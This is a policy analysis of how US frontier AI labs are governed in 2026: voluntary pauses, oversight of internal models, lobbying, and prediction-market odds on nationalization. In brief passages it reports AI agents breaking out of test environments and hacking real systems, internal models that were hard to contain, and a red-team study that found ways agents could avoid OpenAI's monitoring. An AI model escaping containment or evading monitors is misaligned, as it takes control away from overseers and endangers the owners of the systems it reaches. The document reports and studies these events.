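The larger difficulty is enforcement. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Competitors that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each lab adopts the limits individually, which lowers the legal risk but leaves every lab free to drop them.

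A lab can slow down on its own, but the labs probably can't bind one another to do so without the government's help. The Defense Production Act already gives the government a way to help, through voluntary agreements that give participating companies a defense against antitrust suits.

### "Police yourselves"

Two months earlier, on September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding." It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

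Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." He saw the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. David Sacks, who was still advising Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, but Amodei called the accord only "a start." The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

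The accord therefore encouraged the labs to have safety controls but let them decide when to stop. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. Officials may have heard about the steps in advance, since Anthropic had promised in June to show the government some models earlier, but advance notice alone would not have given them a vote.

### Models that never leave the lab

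Before labs sell their models, their engineers use them to write code, run experiments and help train the next generation. The best internal models are stronger than any the public can buy. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

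This gap may grow. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

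Trump's June order on reviewing models before release barely applies to models that a lab never shares. The government's 30 days of access are counted back from the date a lab shares a model with other partners, and these models have no such date. The secret framework might go further, but it would still depend on the lab's cooperation.

Other arrangements cover part of the gap:

| Arrangement | Does it reach a model used only inside a lab? | Main weakness |
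|---|---|---|
| Review under the June 2026 order | If the lab brings the model forward | Voluntary, and limited to cyber capabilities |
| Export controls | Partly; the June 12 letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff | No direct power over American staff, and doubtful legal authority |
| Reporting under the Defense Production Act | Yes, if the Commerce Department orders another survey | Gives officials information but no power to stop anything |
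| California's 2025 law on frontier developers | Yes; large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Applies only above a threshold of computing power |
| Evaluators invited by the lab | Yes | The lab chooses them and sets the terms |

The threshold in the California law is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in President Biden's reporting rule. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that in a single training run, often far less, as 凤凰网 also reported. California also counts later fine-tuning, so its law may still cover some of these models, but Biden's rule would probably have missed most of them if it had been revived unchanged.

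METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has seen more of this work than any other outside group. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information from the resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, as would a congressional committee unless it issued a subpoena. Anthropic's reason for the cuts was that the material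 could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, and a safety advocate might agree with it.

Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The researchers could do this testing only because OpenAI gave them access.

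Anthropic has since given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't remove them.

### Money and officials in Washington

Labs also have some influence over the rules they may face. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from roughly $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024, though these are very small sums for companies of their size.

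Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier developers. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stricter AI rules. The midterm totals must be higher, since both figures date from at least eight months before the vote.

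Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main political committee supporting Trump. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump.

Several officials have come from the industry, though generally from its investors and suppliers. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and in November 2025 The New York Times counted 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments. He denied a conflict of interest. Sriram Krishnan joined the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came from Scale AI, which sells training data to labs. An investor with shares in hundreds of AI companies may want light regulation for all of them without caring much about any one lab.

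The effect of this money is unclear. The industry's clearest success came in May, when Trump called off the stricter draft order on model review after hearing from Musk and others. Musk's donations probably helped him get a hearing, but Brockman's gift didn't stop officials from asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 a month later. Johnson describes a midterm election shaped partly by voters' backlash against AI, data centers and Silicon Valley's influence. The labs are also spending against each other, and Anthropic's $20 million went to people who want the government to have more power over labs, including Anthropic.

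### Freer to slow down than to speed up

So far, the labs have had the most freedom when they wanted to move more slowly than the government did. The White House wanted them to press ahead, but it isn't publicly known to have done anything to stop Anthropic's delay. In June, when Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to sell new models sooner than officials liked, the officials largely got their way.

The law partly explains the difference. The government can use export controls to keep a finished model off the market, at least until a court overrules it, but it has no comparable power to make a lab train a new one. Still, a six-week pause is only a mild test of the government's tolerance. The White House might have reacted very differently if Anthropic had stopped for two years, or if an agency had been counting on the delayed model. Anthropic has already faced consequences for refusing the Pentagon's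 terms.

The labs may just have been acting before somebody made them, and Anthropic had good reason to. In June it lost the use of two models over a single jailbreak, and the Commerce Department kept the power to impose controls again. Anthropic later decided to withhold new models until its misuse classifiers improved, which addressed much the same weakness. The labs also faced pressure from Congress. The Democrats won the House on November 3, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority.

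The timing doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because both companies had slowed some work before the election. Fortune (2026) was already reporting temporary changes of pace in early September. Some of the pressure also came from private citizens and the labs' own employees. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, as Nolan reports. Anthropic's leaders may also simply have been worried, because they had just seen AI agents from several companies break out of test environments and hack real systems.

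A lab can reverse a voluntary pause as easily as it began one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing," not case-by-case decisions to slow down. Competition adds pressure to resume, since a lab that pauses loses ground to any rival that keeps going. Competitors probably constrain a lab's decisions about pausing more than the federal government does.

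Amodei proposes that labs give up some of this autonomy. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Labs would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and the government could block both commercial releases and the training or use of models inside a lab. He wants the government to follow a defined process so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secretive. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for this, although proposing the first draft of a law also gives a company influence over it. Under such a law, Anthropic could still delay a model on its own, but it would need the government's agreement to resume.

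## What prediction markets say about nationalization

People can bet, with real or play money, on whether the US government will take over an AI lab. In 2026 the odds on such questions ranged from about 4 percent to 79 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in wording and deadlines, so the rules of a bet matter at least as much as its odds.

### How a price becomes a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the contract costs 40 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 50 percent chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and someone who thinks it has a 30 percent chance expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Trading should push the price toward a level that reflects traders' collective beliefs, so people read a price of 40 cents as a 40 percent chance.

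Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets according to The Information, use real money. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, written Ṁ, so a trader who is badly wrong loses little except standing on the site. Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines the probabilities its users enter. They don't tie up money, but they also can't make any by correcting a bad forecast.

### The questions and their rules

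Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has the most detailed rules, with separate prices for soft and hard nationalization. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* covers a single lab. The questions on Kalshi and Metaculus are about control of any AI company or project, and Polymarket's is about shares. All the prices below predate the November midterm elections, and several predate the export-control order of June 12.

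| Question | Site | What counts | Deadline | Price | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization of any frontier lab | Manifold | Two of three kinds of federal control, or hard nationalization | January 1, 2030 | 79%, June 2026 | Ṁ8,274 by September 2025, including the next row |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier lab | Manifold | Majority ownership with voting rights, or comprehensive control | January 1, 2030 | 47%, September 2025 | See above |
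| Control of any AI company or project | Kalshi | "Operational control" of a private one | Before 2030 | 40%, early June 2026 | 419 contracts |
| Control of any US AI company or project | Metaculus | The government "takes control" | Before 2029 | 23%, June 2026 | None; 82 forecasters by November 2025 |
| Control of OpenAI or its major technologies | Manifold | Dominant managerial authority, or the use of it | Before 2030 | 21%, February 2026 | Ṁ21,000 |
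| A stake in OpenAI | Polymarket | Any direct equity, or a binding agreement to acquire it | December 31, 2026 | 16%, July 2026 | About $1,000 |
| A stake in Anthropic | Polymarket | The same | December 31, 2026 | 20%, July 2026 | About $1,000 |
| Stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic | Kalshi | At least 1 percent of each | January 2029 | About 50%, August 2026 | None |

Nobody had traded on the question in the last row, so its displayed price of 50 percent is not evidence of what anyone believed. It was probably either a default or the midpoint between unfilled offers.

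Some of the questions are worded loosely enough to cause disputes. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) reproduces Kalshi's one-sentence rule, which leaves "operational control" undefined. "Private" could mean not owned by the government or not listed on a stock exchange, a distinction that matters because Anthropic and SpaceX both went public in 2026. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* depends partly on whether leading news networks or the government use the word "nationalization." It excludes relationships like the government's with military contractors, so a lab that became a contractor like Lockheed would not count as nationalized. In Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta*, the question's creator admitted not knowing how to treat complicated forms of ownership.

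Manifold's prices are also hard to reconcile with each other. In June 2026, traders put the chance that the government would nationalize a top US lab by 2030 at 65 percent, according to CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*. That is well above the 47 percent for hard nationalization of any frontier lab, although part of the gap may exist because the 65 percent price is nine months more recent and its market's deadline is a year later. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* stood at only 23 percent in September 2025. With real money at stake, traders would have a reason to buy the lower-priced contract and sell the higher-priced one.

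### Converting to yearly odds

A longer deadline gives an event more time to happen, so prices with different deadlines aren't directly comparable. One way to compare them is to convert each price to a yearly chance, assuming that chance is the same every year. A 47 percent chance of nationalization over the five years from January 2025 leaves a 53 percent chance that it doesn't happen. The yearly chance of no nationalization is the fifth root of 0.53, or about 0.88, so the yearly chance of nationalization is about 12 percent.

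That calculation slightly overstates the market's stability. According to Manifold, the price was actually 45 percent in January 2025, and it was 47 percent in September, with 4.3 years left. On those figures, the yearly chance rose from about 11 percent in January to about 14 percent in September.

| Question | Raw price | Years left | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard nationalization of any frontier lab (Manifold) | 47% | 4.3 | 14% |
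| Control of any AI company or project (Kalshi) | 40% | 3.6 | 13% |
| Control of any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | 23% | 2.6 | 10% |
| Control of OpenAI (Manifold) | 21% | 3.9 | 6% |
| A stake in OpenAI (Polymarket) | 16% | 0.5 | 31% |

Most of the difference between Kalshi's 40 percent and Metaculus's 23 percent disappears when both are adjusted to the same deadline. The market on a government stake in OpenAI has the lowest raw price in the table but the highest yearly chance, because its price covers less than six months.

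The assumption of a constant chance is probably wrong. If models keep getting more capable, a takeover may be more likely in 2029 than in 2026. The presidency also changes hands on January 20, 2029. Metaculus's question ends just before that date, while Kalshi's covers most of the next president's first year.

The odds that something will happen by a deadline can also fall simply because less time remains. The Motley Fool's *Will Trump Nationalize SpaceX?* reports that the odds of the government nationalizing SpaceX, which owns xAI, by January 2027 fell from around 11 percent in August 2025 to roughly 4 percent in July 2026, and treats the drop as traders losing faith in the idea. But an 11 percent chance spread evenly over 17 months leaves about 4 percent for the last six, so the passage of time would explain almost all of the drop.

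The odds on government control of OpenAI fell by more than the passage of time explains. They were 37 percent in November 2024 (Manifold), 30 percent in April 2025 (Manifold) and 21 percent in February 2026. Time alone would have lowered them to about 30 percent by then, so traders had become more doubtful. In contrast, the forecast for Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) rose from 20 percent in late 2025 to 23 percent on June 4, 2026 (Metaculus). Because half a year less remained, the implied chance per year rose from about 7 percent to 10 percent. Hegseth's blacklisting of Anthropic in the meantime may have raised the forecast, but a few forecasters joining or leaving could also have moved it.

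### Would the events of 2026 count?

Manifold's rule for soft nationalization is stricter than the general definition. A lab must come under direct federal oversight in at least two of three categories, and meeting any one of a category's listed conditions satisfies that category.

| Category | Some of the listed conditions | Closest event in 2026 | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight; two government seats on the board; federal approval of executives | None publicly known | No |
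| Operations | Federal licenses for large training runs; approval needed for any foreign customer | Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic | Arguably, for 18 days |
| Finance | Shares with veto rights; more than 25 percent of the votes; mandatory profit-sharing | Talks about stakes in the labs | No |

The license requirement in Lutnick's letter may not meet the condition about foreign customers, since Anthropic could still sell its older models abroad. The rule also sets no minimum duration for a condition. Anthropic's promise to show officials some models early might also count, because the Commerce Department can reimpose controls if the company breaks its commitments. But both the license requirement and the promise fall under operations, so on a fair reading of the rule, Anthropic satisfied at most one category and the government had not softly nationalized it.

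The answer would be the opposite if Trump had also obtained a golden share in Anthropic like the one he has in US Steel, because the company would then have met the financial condition. Altman's proposed 5 percent would not be enough unless the shares carried vetoes. Bernie Sanders's plan to take 50 percent would satisfy the financial category, and probably the management one once the public's commission had put its own people on the board. But it could fail Manifold's ownership test for hard nationalization, because half is not a majority.

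Read literally, the conditions would cover some ordinary arrangements. One is federal approval for deploying models to government customers, though agencies already have to authorize the software they use. Another is a profit cap for private investors, which OpenAI had until its restructuring in October 2025. The requirement of direct federal oversight should exclude such cases. The rule also names OpenAI where it should refer to any lab, and it doesn't give the "specified" computing thresholds it mentions.

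The question about control of OpenAI uses a different test, and Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* applies the same definition to Anthropic. "Control" includes exercising dominant managerial authority over a lab's frontier models, even if the government has no formal position in the company. The OpenAI question's examples count forcibly shutting down the lab as control, but not buying its models under a special contract. A trader could argue that the government exercised this kind of authority when it got Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Another could reply that the government only restricted who could use the models and never managed them, and that the company stayed open. So the same event might count as taking control of Anthropic but not as soft nationalization, even though taking control sounds more drastic.

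### Few traders and long waits

A price is informative when many people have had a reason to correct it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, trusted a 20 percent chance that Iran's supreme leader would soon be out of power because several thousand people had put $6 million into the question. Traders had exchanged 419 contracts on Kalshi's question about control of an AI company, according to Octagon AI, which publishes automated reports on such markets. Each contract pays out $1, so the traders had at most $419 at stake between them. In April 2026 the price fell from 43 to 34 percent and returned to 43 two days later, with no apparent news to explain either move.

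Manifold's question on soft and hard nationalization is barely more active. In the eight months to September 2025, users traded only Ṁ735 on it, spread over 12 possible outcomes, and most of the prices for individual labs did not change. One of the highest prices for hard nationalization was 39 percent, for an unnamed "other" AI company, compared with 21 percent for OpenAI. Traders probably had no good reason to think an unnamed company was almost twice as likely as OpenAI to be taken over. More likely, nobody had bothered to correct the price.

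Traders have less reason to correct a wrong price when a contract takes years to pay out. In June 2026 a Kalshi contract that paid $1 if the government took control cost 40 cents, and one that paid $1 if it didn't cost 62. A trader who could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere could turn 62 cents into about 71 by 2030, so buying the second contract made sense only if they thought the chance of a takeover was below 29 percent. By the same arithmetic, buying the first made sense only if they thought it was above 46 percent. Anyone whose estimate fell between those figures had no financial reason to trade. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions, which narrows the range, but its fees widen it.

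Kalshi also bars people with inside information from trading on the question. The rule protects other traders but excludes officials and executives who might know about a planned takeover. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading makes prices more accurate, which would be especially useful here because much of the relevant policy is secret.

Questions about a definite event that will be settled soon attract more interest. CoinRithm's June 19 listing also includes two Manifold questions about when Anthropic would restore Fable 5. One, on whether Europeans would get it back before July 1, stood at 51 percent with roughly Ṁ22,400 apparently traded, nearly three times the September figure for the nationalization question. The model returned on July 1, missing the deadline by a day. Traders could learn the answer within two weeks, and they didn't have to argue about what "control" meant.

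### The June 2026 jump

The sharpest price movements followed President Trump's remarks about taking stakes in leading AI companies. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026) reported that the odds of a government stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18 to 64 percent in three days, and called this a "regime change in market expectations." The article doesn't name the exchange.

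On Kalshi, the daily moves listed by Octagon AI (2026) were almost as large, but they went in both directions. The price rose from 19 to 55 percent on June 5, fell from 40 to 26 on June 9, and rose from 24 to 44 the next day. Later in the month it was 32 percent. Octagon AI attributes the June 10 rise mainly to news that was five days old, and an earlier rise to OpenAI's launch of new business products, which had no obvious connection to government shares. These explanations look like headlines matched to each move after the fact.

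Polymarket's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* had only $1,150 in total trading on OpenAI by mid-May, when the price was 13 percent. That month Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* warned that the market had only about $3,000 of visible offers and that small orders could move the price. By mid-July total trading was below $2,000, according to rounded figures in Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?*, a copy of the Polymarket listing. So less than $850 was traded in the two months that included Trump's remarks.

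The July price was 16 percent, only slightly higher than in May. Time alone would have lowered Prediction Hunt's 64 percent to about 57 by then. The remaining gap between 57 and 16 percent is probably a correction, though it could partly reflect a difference between exchanges. The price was this low even though a more definite plan, for a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, had appeared since June. A source told Axios that those talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). By early December, no stake was publicly known. That does not prove the 64 percent wrong, since an event with a 64 percent chance fails to happen 36 percent of the time, but Prediction Hunt itself had warned that a deal would need legal authority and a valuation within seven months.

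The jump therefore shows that a few traders took Trump's remarks seriously. It is very little evidence about control of the labs, because Polymarket's rule would count a government stake of a single share without voting rights, but not an order to withdraw a model.

The soft nationalization question was a better test of whether forecasters reacted to the export-control order. A week after Lutnick's letter, the price was 78.6 percent, according to CoinRithm's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, almost exactly what it had been in January 2025. Only 12 people had made forecasts on the question in its first year and a half, so the price was probably unchanged because few of them were paying attention. If it did reflect their current views, theYearly chance they implied had risen from 26 to 35 percent, because less time was left.

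### A forecasting workshop's answer

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, gives a more careful estimate. They asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely a government-led project was to be the first to build a specified kind of very advanced AI, assuming that someone in the United States built it by 2035. Before giving their estimates, the participants saw how often the government had led comparable past projects, such as the atomic bomb and early computers, and discussed the evidence together.

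The average answer was 34 percent, with forecasters at 28 percent and policy experts at 40. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent range of 11 to 61 percent. The group was also small, at eleven people, but unlike most Manifold traders, they had to consider several ways the government might take the lead.

| Form of government-led project | Chance |
|---|---|
| A consortium led by the government | 14% |
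| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A nationalized company | 4% |
| A private company under legal compulsion | 3% |

Only 7 of the 34 percentage points are for the government taking over a company or forcing it to work. Another 23 are for a consortium or a contractor, either of which could leave the labs in private hands. A bet on nationalization might well lose in those cases, even though the government would be leading the country's most important AI project.
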